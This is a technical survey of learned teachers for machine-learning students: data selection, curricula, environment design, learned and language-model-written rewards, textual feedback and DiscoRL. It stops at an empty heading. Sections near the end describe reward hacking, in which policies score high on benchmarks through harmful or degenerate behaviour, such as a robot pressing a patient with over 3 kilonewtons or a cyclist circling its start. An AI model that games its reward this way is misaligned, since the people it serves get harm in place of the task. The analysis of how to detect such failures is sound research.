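| Penalty methods | Gradient training on a loss the teacher can change; usually memory for a second copy | A loss on which the student can train directly | A finite penalty, or noise if the penalty is large |
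| Evolution strategies | Any learner that is cheap enough to train many times | Any numerical score | Noise and blurring |
| Reinforcement learning | Any learner that is cheap enough to train many times; a teacher that samples its moves | Any numerical score | Noise, and bias from short runs or proxy rewards |
| Saxena and colleagues' method | A reinforcement learner with an entropy bonus and a nearly ideal policy; a teacher that sets rewards | A score of the student's behaviour, differentiable in the reward parameters | Mismatch between the student's policy and the ideal one |

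## Early teacher agents that choose data and tasks

Between 2018 and 2023, several research groups built teachers that chose a student's training examples, its tasks or the size of its training steps. Most of them trained the teacher by reinforcement learning. The students, such as image classifiers, agents in grid mazes and simulated walkers, were small enough for a group to train hundreds of them. A recurring difficulty was describing different students to the teacher in the same form.

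### Keeping or dropping training examples

Fan and colleagues left the student's training procedure almost unchanged. Training examples arrive in random mini-batches, small groups that the student would normally learn from in a single step. The teacher keeps or drops each example in the batch. The student updates its parameters only once the kept examples fill a whole batch, so every update uses the same number of examples as it would without a teacher.

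The teacher bases each decision on three kinds of information:

- the example itself: its label and, for text, its length
- the student: the number of batches so far, the average training loss and the best validation loss
- the two together: the probability the student gives to each class, and the example's rank within the batch by loss and by margin (the probability of the correct class minus that of the strongest wrong one)

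For a problem with ten classes, this comes to 25 numbers. They pass through a hidden layer of 12 units to give a probability of keeping the example, so the teacher has only about 325 parameters.

The teacher receives a single reward at the end of the student's training, equal to $-\log(t/T)$, where $t$ is the number of batches after which the student first passes a chosen accuracy on held-out data and $T$ is a fixed maximum. The reward is about 0.69 if the student passes at half the maximum and 2.3 if it passes at a tenth. When the student was a simple network learning to recognise handwritten digits, training the teacher took about 50 student training runs.

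To test the teacher, Fan and colleagues split each training set in two. They trained the teacher on one half, froze it, and had it teach a fresh student on the other. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the student reached 96% accuracy with roughly 45% of the training examples that an untaught student needed. The figure was about 50% on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs, and about 75% on IMDB, a set of film reviews to classify as positive or negative. Dropping the same proportion of examples at random did worse, so the gain came from which examples the teacher dropped. These counts exclude the dropped examples, though the student still has to compute a prediction for each of them. But a taught student on CIFAR-10 also took less time to train, not counting the time spent training the teacher.

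Most of these gains were in speed. To improve final accuracy, Fan and colleagues changed the teacher's reward to the student's held-out accuracy after 15 passes through the data. A student then reached 89.46% accuracy on the film reviews, compared with 88.54% without a teacher and 88.80% with self-paced learning, a hand-written rule that starts with easy examples and gradually adds harder ones.

They also tested the teacher on different students. A teacher trained with a 32-layer image network sped up the training of a 110-layer one on the other half of CIFAR-10. In a harder test, they trained the teacher with a simple network on MNIST digits, then used it to teach a 32-layer network on CIFAR-10 photographs. That network reached a satisfactory accuracy with roughly half the usual training data. Transfer from CIFAR-10 to MNIST also worked. Narvekar and Stone later wrote that a new "task" in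 this work meant a new sample from the same data. That description fits the split-half tests but not the transfer between MNIST and CIFAR-10, which changed both the architecture and the data.

The teacher learned opposite strategies for images and film reviews. On both image sets, it dropped more and more examples as training went on, mostly ones the student already found easy. On the reviews, it began with easy examples. Fan and colleagues suggest that hard reviews are more likely to contain noise and that the text network is more sensitive to a bad start. A teacher trained on images would therefore probably have taught the text student badly. It also could not have been used on the reviews as it was, because the film-review teacher took 10 inputs instead of 25. The teachers for MNIST and CIFAR-10 had the same number of inputs because both image sets happen to have ten classes.

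Removing the label inputs on MNIST did little harm, while removing either of the other two groups eliminated the teacher's benefit. This suggests that the teacher had learned something like skipping examples the student already gets right, a rule that would carry over to many image sets with clean labels. A person could write that rule by hand, but the comparisons included only random dropping and self-paced learning, which favours easy examples, the wrong choice for images. The teacher did transfer, but it isn't clear that the transfer required a learned teacher.

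### Carrying curricula to new students and new tasks

A reinforcement learner gains little from tasks that it always fails or has already mastered. A curriculum is a sequence of tasks planned to avoid both. One automatic method, ALP-GMM, tracks the student's scores across a continuous space of tasks. It draws most new tasks from regions where recent scores differ most from earlier scores on similar tasks. But it has to search the whole space again for every new student.

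Portelas, Romac and colleagues (2020), in *Meta Automatic Curriculum Learning*, wanted to reuse what earlier searches had found, even for a student whose body and learning method are unknown. Their method, AGAIN, has five steps:

1. The new student trains for a while under ALP-GMM, with plenty of random exploration.
2. It takes a pre-test on tasks spread evenly over the task space.
3. The program finds the earlier students with the most similar pre-test scores and picks the one that ended up most capable.
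4. It retrieves that student's recorded curriculum and deletes the regions where little progress occurred.
5. The new student works through this curriculum, moving to the next stage once its average reward matches what the earlier student earned there. ALP-GMM still supplies some of the tasks, in case the new student needs something different.

AGAIN is a borderline case of a learned teacher because no outer loop adjusts its parameters. It consists of a library of teaching outputs and a fixed rule for choosing among them.

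The main test was a simulated obstacle course. One task parameter set the spacing of the walls and another the height of the gate in each wall. Some students had two legs and found low gates easiest, while others were two-armed climbers that did best with high gates. Limb lengths varied by up to half. The library held the records of 128 earlier students. Each of 64 new students took a pre-test of 225 tasks after 2 million of its 10 million training steps. By the end of training, they had mastered an average of 41% of the test tasks, compared with 31% for students that started afresh with ALP-GMM. The ALP-GMM students had an extra half million steps to make up for the pre-test.

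In a control experiment, choosing an earlier student at random gave a smaller gain, so the match mattered. In another, choosing one by its true body type, which AGAIN doesn't know, was no better by the end of training, so the pre-test seems to have captured the necessary information about the student's body. A method that gradually widens the range of tasks from an easy starting point failed with most students, because it had no information about which tasks were easy for which body.

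Portelas and colleagues tested unfamiliar students more closely in a toy world of 400 cells. A simulated student could practise only in unlocked cells, and enough practice in one cell unlocked its neighbours. Students differed in which cell was unlocked first, so there were 400 types. With a library covering only 10% of the types, the teacher beat ALP-GMM on a random sample of new students. The teacher therefore transferred to student types it had not encountered, although all of them learned by the same simple rules.

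The obstacle course also didn't test everything the method was designed to handle. The students' bodies varied, but they all used the same learning algorithm, Soft Actor-Critic, so the results don't show that a curriculum recorded with one algorithm helps a student that uses another. The task space was also the same throughout. Building the library took a lot of training, 1.28 billion steps in total if each earlier student trained for 10 million.

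AGAIN can help even without a library. In another walking task, Portelas and colleagues trained a short-legged student once, extracted a curriculum from the record of that run, and retrained the student from scratch. The retrained student mastered 19.0% of the test tasks, significantly more than with ALP-GMM alone and close to the 20.1% reached with a hand-made curriculum. Some of the benefit of a recorded curriculum may therefore come from skipping unproductive exploration, which requires no knowledge of other students.

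In the same year, *Generalizing Curricula for Reinforcement Learning* (Narvekar and Stone, 2020) kept the kind of student fixed and changed the task. Its teacher was a neural network that took as input the student's estimates of how good each action was in each position, stored as a table of action values, and the target task, given as the coordinates of a start and a goal. The network processed the two inputs separately, multiplied the results element by element, and estimated how good each possible next lesson would be. Its reward was the negative of the number of steps the student needed to learn. Because the target task was an input, a single teacher could produce a curriculum for a target not used in its training.

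The world was a grid of 100 cells divided into four connected rooms, which gives 9,900 possible pairs of start and goal cells. In one experiment, every target task was new to the teacher. After about 300 targets, its curricula began to outperform training directly on the target. In a stricter experiment, Narvekar and Stone withheld all tasks that led from the top-left room to the bottom-right room. After 200 training episodes on other targets, the teacher's curricula also helped with the withheld tasks.

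The set of lessons made this much easier. Eight lessons taught the student to walk from one room to a neighbouring room, and a ninth placed it in the goal's room and taught it to reach the goal. Narvekar and Stone designed these lessons so that each target would have a natural curriculum. For the withheld targets, the teacher had to combine familiar room-to-room moves in a new order. This is task transfer, but within one building, and a person had already broken the task into lessons. The teacher also relied on every student having a table with the same layout, so a student that stored its knowledge in a neural network would need a different teacher.

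### Describing a student by its behaviour

*Reinforcement Teaching*, first released in 2022 and published in a journal in 2023, tried to remove this dependence on the student's internal format. It starts by treating the student's learning as a Markov decision process, in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state is the student's current parameters, the action is a change to the student's training, and one episode for the teacher is one student's entire training.

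In principle, the student's parameters contain all the information the teacher needs, but there may be thousands or millions of them, and most differences between two sets of parameters do not affect how the student behaves. A network with a different architecture also has a different number of parameters, so the same teacher could not take them as input.

The solution was a component called the parametric-behaviour embedder. It draws a random batch of inputs that the student has encountered and records the student's output for each. A small neural network turns each input-output pair into a vector, and these vectors are pooled, for example by averaging, into one vector whose length is the same for any student architecture. An older method also described networks by their outputs, but on a fixed set of probe inputs. When a teacher used that description to control a student's step size, the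 student's accuracy stalled at about 40%, perhaps because probes chosen in advance stop being informative as the student changes.

The second component was the reward. If $m(\theta)$ is the student's performance and $m^*$ the target level, the teacher receives

$$r=-\mathbf{1}[m(\theta')<m^*]+m(\theta')-m(\theta)$$

after the student moves from parameters $\theta$ to $\theta'$. The first term is −1 for every step on which the student is still below the target, so the teacher should get it there quickly. The other two terms are the learning progress, which is a measured-progress reward. Suppose that the target is 95% accuracy. An action that raises accuracy from 30% to 35% earns −0.95, and one that lowers it to 25% earns −1.05, whereas the first term alone would give −1 in both cases.

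The progress terms add up to the student's final performance minus its initial performance. This sum is nearly the same for every student that reaches the target, so the extra reward should speed up the teacher's learning without changing which way of teaching is best. The argument holds exactly only if later rewards count as much as earlier ones, but the teachers that set step sizes discounted rewards by 1% per step.

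*Reinforcement Teaching* tested both components on curricula for reinforcement learners. In a maze and in a grid of four rooms, the teacher chose where the student started. In Fetch Reach, a simulated robot arm, it chose how far away the goals could be. The 2022 version reports the average area under the student's learning curve, where higher is better:

| Teacher's information about the student | Teacher's reward | Four Rooms | Fetch Reach |
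|---|---|---|---|
| Embedder | Learning progress | 26.5 | 34.6 |
| Hand-made features | Learning progress | 24.6 | 31.2 |
| Raw parameters | Learning progress | 2.1 | 13.9 |
| Embedder | −1 per step until the target | 20.3 | 16.5 |
| Embedder | Fan and colleagues' reward | 23.6 | 14.2 |

Raw parameters clearly worked poorly when the student was a neural network. In the maze, where the student was a small table, a teacher with raw parameters did about as well as one with the embedder, which fits Narvekar and Stone's success with tables. The reward mattered a great deal on the robot arm.

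The embedder's advantage over hand-made features was much smaller, about 8% in Four Rooms and not statistically significant on the robot arm. Those features were just the teacher's action, the student's scores on the practice task and the target task, and the number of episodes so far. For choosing among about ten lessons, a few scores seem to describe a student nearly as well as a learned summary of its behaviour.

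For the final test, the researchers froze each teacher and gave it a newly initialised student. In the maze, the teacher first chose starting points near the goal and moved them further away as the student improved. But the new student used the same algorithm and environment as before, and each environment had its own teacher. The curriculum experiments therefore show transfer only between students with different random initial parameters.

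In the experiments on step sizes, the student was an image classifier or a similar network, and the teacher halved, kept or doubled the step size after each update. The student used Adam, an optimiser that already adapts its steps and is hard to improve on. On an artificial classification problem, only teachers with the embedder clearly beat the best constant step size. These teachers also worked on networks that were narrower and deeper, or wider and shallower, than the one they had trained with. This transfer was less successful when the student used plain gradient descent instead of Adam.

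To get a more general teacher, the researchers built a "training gym" that generated a new problem for every student. A randomly initialised network labelled 4,000 random inputs, and the student had to learn the labels. The teacher trained only on these problems, but it beat the best constant step size on MNIST and on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images. This included tests where the student was a convolutional network, a type of image network absent from the gym. A teacher that received only the time step and the student's accuracy also learned to teach in the gym, but its skill did not transfer well to the real images. This is the best evidence for the embedder, because the two teachers differed in how the student was represented to them, and only the skill of the teacher with the embedder transferred well.

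On CIFAR-10, however, the constant step size performed best. The authors suggest that training in the gym had not prepared the teacher for the difficulties of that data set. All of these problems had ten classes, as in Fan and colleagues' tests, and the embedder as built required every student to have outputs of the same size. Training was also very short, with each student making one pass through 10,000 images, which is 156 updates on MNIST, 78 on CIFAR-10 and 39 on Fashion-MNIST. A step-size rule that works over 39 updates may work poorly over 39,000, because schedules tuned for a short horizon performed badly in Wu and colleagues' experiments. The teacher had probably learned something general about the early phase of training on easy classification problems.

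### A teacher that designs environments on a budget

A more recent teacher, SHED, builds practice environments for reinforcement learners (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026, *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning*). It describes the student by its test scores and updates them after every lesson. For example, it sets the gravity, wind and turbulence in a moon-landing game, and eight features of the terrain in a walking game. The aim is a student that does well in environments it has never seen. Most methods with this aim assume that the student can practise in unlimited environments, but SHED's students get only 50.

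The hierarchy in the title is the familiar one of outer and inner loop. Before each lesson, the student attempts 10 to 15 fixed evaluation environments, and its scores are the teacher's only information about it. The teacher then sets the parameters of the next environment, the student practises there, and a new round of scores determines the reward:

$$R=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\omega_i-\eta\,\frac{\text{sd}(\omega)}{|\bar\omega|}$$

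Here $\omega_i$ is the change in the student's score on evaluation environment $i$, $\bar\omega$ is the average change, sd is the standard deviation, and $\eta$ sets the strength of the penalty for uneven progress. With three evaluation environments, gains of 10, 10 and 10 earn the full 30 points, while changes of 30, 10 and −10 have the same sum but earn only $30-2\eta$. A drawback is that the penalty becomes very large whenever the average change is close to zero, even if the individual changes are small.

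Li and colleagues trained a diffusion model, which turns random noise into realistic samples, to predict a student's next scores from its current scores and the chosen environment. The teacher then learned from both real and generated lessons, so that it would need fewer real ones. In a separate check, the diffusion model closely reproduced the outcomes of an artificial network that stood in for the student.

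Over five runs in each of three domains (moon landing, walking and mazes), SHED's students scored higher on unseen test environments than those of every rival method. The rivals included random environments and ACCEL, a leading method that makes small changes to environments that proved useful before. Without the diffusion model's invented lessons, the teacher only matched ACCEL in moon landing and mazes, so a good part of SHED's advantage came from those lessons. The short training also put ACCEL at a disadvantage, because each student received 1,000 updates, whereas ACCEL's original experiments used 30,000. The results show that SHED works best when practice is scarce, but ACCEL might well do better than SHED with more practice.

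Unlike the earlier systems, SHED combines Portelas and colleagues' pre-test with a trained teaching policy. Portelas and colleagues had suggested a reinforcement-learning teacher trained across many students as future work. A list of scores also requires less of the student than the embedder does, because the student only has to be able to attempt the evaluation environments, whatever its outputs look like and however it stores its knowledge.

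But the scores are meaningful only for one set of environments, so a teacher trained on moon landing cannot teach walking. Li and colleagues prove that a finite set of evaluation environments can describe a student's abilities, provided that small changes to an environment cause only small changes in performance. Their construction needs a representative environment for every combination of parameter ranges. With eight terrain features and only two ranges for each, that would take 256 environments, whereas the walking experiment used 15.

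The evidence for transfer is also narrower than this design would allow. Each student started from new random parameters, but all used the same learning algorithm. The test environments were new but came from the same adjustable games. The reported scores come from the last of the teacher's 50 training episodes, without a separate test of a frozen teacher on a different kind of student.

Training the teacher took about 2,500 environments, the same number that 50 later students would use with a budget of 50 each. That budget excludes the 10 to 15 further evaluations that each lesson requires. Training the teacher becomes worthwhile after fewer students if practice takes far more resources for later students than for the first ones. For such a case, Li and colleagues propose training the teacher in simulation and then using it to teach real robots. This would work only if students learn in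 roughly the same way in both settings, which Li and colleagues have not yet tested.

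## Teachers that write the student's reward

A teacher that controls a reinforcement learner's rewards can change the student's goal, while one that only picks tasks or examples leaves it alone. This gives the teacher more influence, but the student may earn a high reward from the teacher and still do badly at the actual task. Researchers therefore distinguish the extrinsic or true reward, which defines the task, from intrinsic rewards, which only help the student learn.

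### The optimal reward problem

It seems natural to reward a student for exactly what its designer wants. Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009), in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, showed that this can be a poor choice. They kept the reward, which the student learns from, separate from a fitness function $F$, which scores the student's whole life. The optimal reward for a student $A$ is

$$r^*_A=\arg\max_{r\in\mathcal R_A}\ \mathbb{E}_{E}\big[F(h(A,r,E))\big]$$

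where $\mathcal R_A$ is the set of rewards under consideration, $E$ is an environment drawn at random, and $h(A,r,E)$ is the history that results when $A$ learns in $E$ from the reward $r$. The best reward therefore depends on the student as well as the task.

In one experiment, the student moved around a grid of 36 cells with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rose by one for every step on which it was not hungry. Drinking did not raise fitness, but a thirsty student could not eat. The student used Q-learning, which estimates the return from each action in each situation and usually picks the action with the highest estimate.

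Singh, Lewis and Barto tried 3,240 reward functions over lifetimes of 75,000 steps. The best one gave −0.05 when the student was hungry and thirsty and −0.01 when it was only hungry, a penalty of 0.04 for thirst. It also gave positive rewards when the student was not hungry. Every reward function that beat the best ones based on hunger alone penalised thirst, but only a narrow range of penalties worked. Under some of the other reward functions, the student was thirsty far less often but ate less.

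With unlimited experience, a Q-learner would learn on its own that drinking makes eating possible. The penalty spares a short-lived student some of that learning. In *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis claimed more generally that well-designed internal rewards can compensate for an agent's limits.

### Potential-based shaping

Extra rewards can also teach a student the wrong behaviour. In lecture slides, Klassen (2016) describes a 1998 experiment in which Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal but did not penalise it for riding away. The cyclist learned to ride in circles around its starting point.

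Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards avoid this problem. The designer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential. A move from $s$ to $s'$ then earns the extra reward

$$F(s,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, by which a reward shrinks for each step of delay.

A chain of three states, A, B and a goal, shows how this works. From A, the student can stay or move to B, and from B it can go back to A or on to the goal. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1 and ends the episode. The discount factor is 0.9.

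Suppose the designer adds 0.5 for every move from A to B. Going straight to the goal from A is worth $0.5+0.9\times1=1.4$. Shuttling between A and B forever is worth $0.5/(1-0.81)\approx2.63$, so the best policy never reaches the goal.

Suppose the designer instead gives B a potential of 0.5 and the other two states 0. In the table, a move's value is the discounted return if the student makes that move and then acts as well as possible.

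| Move | True reward | Extra reward | Value without extra rewards | Value with extra rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at A | 0 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| A to B | 0 | 0.45 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| B back to A | 0 | −0.50 | 0.81 | 0.31 |
| B to goal | 1 | −0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |

The student still gets an immediate reward for moving to B, but a round trip now earns $0.45-0.9\times0.5=0$. Both moves from B lose the same 0.5 in value, so their order stays the same. In general, the extra rewards along a path of $T$ steps add up to

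$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between cancels. The first term on the right is zero if the path ends at a goal with zero potential, and it fades away if the path never ends. What remains depends only on where the student started, so it cannot favour one policy over another. Ng, Harada and Russell also proved a converse: any other kind of added reward can make a worse policy look best in some environment.

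The guarantee covers which policy is best, but not how fast a student finds it. According to Wiewiora's *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, a Q-learner with potential-based rewards makes the same updates as one that lacks them but starts with the potential added to its value estimates. So the shaping amounts to a head start, and a good one requires a rough idea of the solution. In tests on a running humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that these rewards sped up learning only marginally, although learning was less sensitive to their scale than to the scale of ordinary shaping rewards.

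The optimal reward problem, by contrast, allows rewards that change the best policy, provided the actual student ends up with higher fitness. This can help a limited student more, but it gives up the guarantee.

### Learning a reward through the student's update

Singh, Lewis and Barto found their rewards by exhaustive search, which is impractical for a reward function with thousands of parameters. *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, from 2010, replaced the search with a gradient, but only for agents that plan with a model of the environment. Zheng, Oh and Singh (2018), in *On Learning Intrinsic Rewards for Policy Gradient Methods*, extended the idea to students that learn. Their teacher is a neural network with parameters $\eta$ that gives an intrinsic reward for each action in each situation. Training repeats four steps:

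1. The student, with parameters $\theta$, acts in the environment and collects both true and intrinsic rewards.
2. It updates its policy to increase their weighted sum: $\theta'=\theta+\alpha\nabla_\theta J^{\text{ex+in}}(\theta)$.
3. The program estimates how the true return alone would change with the updated parameters, $\nabla_{\theta'}J^{\text{ex}}$. It reuses the experience from step 1 and corrects for the change in action probabilities.
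4. The teacher's parameters move in the direction $\nabla_\eta J^{\text{ex}}=\nabla_{\theta'}J^{\text{ex}}\,\nabla_\eta\theta'$.

The last formula is a meta-gradient through a single student update. Suppose a student chooses between two buttons and presses the right-hand one with probability sigmoid($\theta$), starting from $\theta=0$. Only the right-hand button earns a true reward, which is 1. The teacher adds an intrinsic reward of $\eta$ for pressing it. For simplicity, the student learns only from the intrinsic reward, with a step size of 1. One update moves the student to $\theta'=0.25\eta$. Near zero, the probability of pressing the right-hand button rises by 0.25 per unit of $\theta'$. The true return therefore rises by about $0.25\times0.25=0.0625$ per unit of $\eta$, so the teacher should raise $\eta$.

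Here the teacher only copies the true reward, but it can do more when the true reward comes late. In tests on five simulated robots, Zheng, Oh and Singh gave students the true reward only every 20 steps and the teacher's intrinsic reward at every step. The intrinsic reward improved performance on four robots and worsened it on the fifth, a four-legged one called Ant. Students that received only the intrinsic reward did about as well on three robots, worse on one and better on one, so the intrinsic reward had captured much of the task.

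Students with the learned reward beat students without it on all 15 Atari games tested, and by more than 10% on nine of them. This evidence is a little weaker than it sounds because, for each game, the researchers tried up to 24 combinations of two settings for the learned reward and reported the best, while students without the learned reward kept their default settings.

No experiment gave a finished reward network to a fresh student. Teacher and student learned together on a single task, so the results show that the teacher helped its own student but not that it learned anything reusable. There was also no guarantee like that of potential-based shaping. The survey *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that a related method from 2020, which learns how strongly to weight a given shaping reward, also lacks such a guarantee.

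### Rewards that cover a whole lifetime

In *What Can Learned Intrinsic Rewards Capture?* (2019), Zheng, Oh and colleagues set out to learn a reward that could be reused with new students. Each student has a lifetime of many episodes. A lifetime starts with a new, randomly initialised student and a newly drawn task, and only the reward network carries over to the next lifetime. The student learns from the intrinsic reward alone, and the teacher's outer objective is the true return summed over the student's whole lifetime.

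The reward network is recurrent, so it can use the student's whole history so far, including earlier episodes, to reward visits to places where the student has not been. The researchers truncated the meta-gradient and trained a second network to estimate the return from the rest of the student's lifetime. The estimate reduces short-horizon bias but probably doesn't remove it.

They tested the method in four small grid worlds:

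- In Empty Rooms, the student had to find an invisible goal that stayed in place for a lifetime of 200 episodes. The learned reward encouraged it to visit new places until it found the goal, and then to keep returning there.
- In Random ABC, three objects had fixed values within a lifetime. B was always bad, while A could be better or worse than C. The learned reward led the student to try A and C in separate episodes and then stick with the better one.
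- Key-Box added a key that the student needed to open the boxes A, B and C. Students that learned from the true reward never opened a box, while those with the learned reward came close to the best possible exploration.
- In Non-stationary ABC, the values of A and C swapped every 250 episodes. The learned reward began to penalise the student's current favourite a few episodes before each swap, which made its behaviour more varied and let it adapt faster.

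The comparison students learned from the true reward, either for each episode or over the lifetime, or from the true reward plus a hand-designed bonus for curiosity or for rarely visited states. None of them had knowledge from earlier lifetimes, so the learned reward had a large advantage. MAML and RL², which pass on a policy instead of a reward, are a fairer comparison because they also learned from many earlier tasks. RL² did better than the learned reward, mainly because its policy could already navigate the grid, while a student with the learned reward started from random behaviour. By the end of training the two were about equal, and the learned reward beat MAML.

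Learning a reward had an advantage when the student changed. Zheng and colleagues reversed the meaning of the student's actions, so that "left" moved it right and "up" moved it down. New students still learned well from the old reward, while the policies from MAML and RL² did poorly. The reward also helped students that had four additional diagonal moves. A reward trained with actor-critic students, which learn a policy and a value estimate together, was useful to a Q-learning student too.

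This is good evidence of student transfer, including transfer to a different learning algorithm. The transfer depended on the choice of inputs, because the network rewarded changes in the student's situation, whatever action had caused them. The 2018 network rewarded particular actions, so reversing their meaning would probably have made its rewards misleading. Task transfer was much narrower, because the test tasks came from the same grid worlds as the training tasks. A learned reward for going to A or C cannot help students in a world without those objects.

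### Reward formulas written by a language model

More recent teachers can write a reward as text. *Dual-Evolving Reinforcement Learning for Automated Reward Design* (Cheng, Li and colleagues, 2025) trained a half-billion-parameter language model to combine a few simple measurements into a reward formula. For household tasks in a text-based simulator called ALFWorld, the measurements were whether the student succeeded ($g_1$) and its average step score in the first, middle and last third of the attempt ($g_2$, $g_3$, $g_4$). One possible formula is $g_1+g_2g_3/2-g_4/3$. The program trained a 1.5-billion-parameter student with each formula and used the student's success on validation tasks as the teacher's reward.

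New students then trained with the formulas that had worked best. On two types of household task they had not trained on, they succeeded 65.0% of the time with a single formula and 76.4% with a sequence of formulas. A leading method with a hand-designed reward reached 56.3%, and a plain average of the four measurements reached 30.5%. With equal compute, the trained teacher also found better formulas than random search or an untrained language model.

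The new task types tested whether the student's skill generalised, not the teacher's, because nobody asked the teacher to write a formula for a different kind of task. The teacher receives the same instruction every time, so it cannot adapt its formula to each student. The formula carried over to the fresh students, but it is a product of teaching rather than the skill of teaching.

### Feedback in words

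A numerical reward measures how good a student's answer was but doesn't show what to change. GRPO, a common reinforcement-learning method for language models, compares several answers to the same problem and reinforces the better ones, so the student learns nothing when all of them are wrong. *RL with Learnable Textual Feedback* (Singh, Sredharan and colleagues, 2026) found that 74% of answer groups gave no learning signal when a model of about one billion parameters trained on programming problems.

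Their system, Bi-NAC, adds a second language model, the teacher, that writes feedback. The student first attempts a problem. The teacher sees the problem and the attempt, but not the correct answer, and writes a comment. The student then revises its answer. Both models receive a reward of 1 if the revised answer is correct and 0 otherwise, so even an accurate comment gets no reward if the revised answer is wrong.

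Singh, Sredharan and colleagues present this as a two-level problem. But the two levels have the same objective, so a perfect solution would be the same as if both models simply trained together to maximise it. The practical difference is an additional term in the teacher's update:

$$(1+\lambda)\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta}\big[R\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(z)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\theta^*}\big[R\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(z)\big]$$

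Here $R$ is the reward, $\pi_\phi(z)$ is the probability that the teacher writes comment $z$, $\lambda$ weights the additional term, $\theta$ is the current student and $\theta^*$ is a fully trained one. The program uses a recent saved version of the student in place of $\theta^*$.

The next table gives results on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, for a teacher and student with about one billion parameters each. The same student reached 36.6% after ordinary GRPO training without feedback.

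| Teacher | Student | Accuracy after revision | Gain from revision (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | Untrained | 35.4% | 9.6 |
| Trained | Untrained | 38.0% | 8.8 |
| Fixed advice to think carefully | Trained | 39.6% | 7.4 |
| Trained, without the additional term | Trained | 41.8% | 9.6 |
| Trained, with the additional term | Trained | 46.6% | 11.4 |

The full system clearly had the highest final accuracy, at 46.6%, but 11.4 points of that came from revision. The student's first attempts were therefore right about 35.2% of the time, slightly less often than after plain GRPO. The teacher made the pair more accurate, but there is no sign that it made the student better at working alone.

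The effect of training only the teacher is also hard to judge. With an untrained student, final accuracy rose from 35.4% to 38.0%, but the gain from revision fell, so first attempts must have been more accurate in the run with the trained teacher. The same student made those attempts in both runs, so chance may explain much of the difference.

With larger models of about eight billion parameters, Bi-NAC reached 56.3% on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, compared with 44.6% for fixed advice. On problems from the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, one round of feedback raised another small model's accuracy from 6.7% to 13.3%. But the competition has only 30 problems a year, so this is an increase from two correct answers to four.

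The closest experiment to a transfer test paired teachers and students from different model families. A Llama student scored 46.8% on MATH-500 with a Qwen teacher and 44.6% with a Llama teacher. A Qwen student scored 47.9% with a Llama teacher and 48.7% with a Qwen teacher. The training method therefore seems to work for mixed pairs, but each pair appears to have trained together, so the results don't show that a finished teacher can help a new student. A single model that wrote its own feedback scored 46.8%, about the same as two separate models (46.6%), so the benefit may come less from a separate teacher than from practice at criticising and revising answers.

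### A reward that suits only one student

The reward for Singh, Lewis and Barto's hungry student probably exploited a quirk of the learner. The student's estimates for all actions started close to zero. If an action earned −0.05, its estimate dropped below zero, so the untried actions looked better and the student tried them next. The researchers suggest that simple rewards for eating did so poorly because they were never negative and so didn't push the student to explore in this way.

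With their discount factor of 0.99, a flat penalty of 0.05 per step is the same as potential-based shaping with a potential of 5 in every state, because $0.99\times5-5=-0.05$. By Wiewiora's result, the penalty has the same effect as raising every starting estimate by 5. It contains no information about food or water. For a Q-learner whose estimates start at −10, an action that earns −0.05 would look slightly better than untried actions after the first try, so the student would tend to repeat it instead of exploring.

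A test with copies of the same student would miss this, because they all share the quirk. The new students need different starting estimates, exploration settings and learning algorithms, as in Zheng and colleagues' test with Q-learning. Each should also train on the true reward alone for comparison, because some students would do well without help. If the reward helps only students with a particular starting point, it probably compensates for a flaw that the students' designers could have fixed directly.

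### A reward that raises the score without the intended behaviour

The outer objective can also be at fault. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) compares systems in which a language model writes reward code, a simulated robot trains on it, and the model revises the code after seeing the results. The language model's parameters stay fixed, so it isn't a learned teacher, but many of these systems select rewards by a benchmark score, much as an outer loop would.

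In one task, a robot had to scratch a patient's itch. A policy trained on a model-written reward scored well on the benchmark, but at one point it pressed on the patient's arm with over 3 kilonewtons of force, roughly the weight of 300 kilograms and enough to cause severe pain. In humanoid walking and crawling tasks, 9 of 67 trained policies earned more than 75% of the benchmark reward, but two of the paper's authors rated the movements of all nine as unnatural. With only two raters, this was a small study, though the failures were obvious.

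Potential-based shaping would not have prevented this, because it preserves whatever the benchmark rewards, including its mistakes. A test on new students would not reveal the problem either, since a capable student would probably learn to press just as hard. The test has to use a measure that was not used to train the teacher, such as contact force or human ratings. The itch-scratching robot, for example, scored high on the benchmark but low on a separate measure based on human preferences. Video alone may not be enough for human raters, since they can't see how hard a robot is pressing.

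Researchers can also check the outer objective before training a teacher on it, by trying to score well without doing the task. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* did this with two hand-written programs for the humanoid robot. One hopped while facing backwards and the other rocked in place, and both earned about as much reward as the trained policies.

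## DiscoRL: a learned update rule tested on new games

A student with a learned reward still needs an algorithm to turn rewards into parameter changes, and people usually design that algorithm by hand. In Q-learning, for example, the target for an estimate is the reward just received plus the discounted best estimate for the next situation. Suppose the current estimate is 2, the reward is 1, the best estimate for the next situation is 3 and the discount factor is 0.9. The target is then $1+0.9\times3=3.7$, and the update raises the estimate towards it. Researchers call this use of one prediction to correct another bootstrapping.

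DiscoRL, which Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind published in *Nature*, replaces the formula for the target with a neural network. The network takes in the student's recent predictions and rewards and produces targets. The student's update then moves its outputs towards those targets. The outer loop adjusts the network so that its students earn higher returns, which makes the network a learned teacher that acts by setting the student's targets. After training, the researchers freeze the network and use it to train new students from scratch, including in games it was not trained on.

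### Learned Policy Gradient

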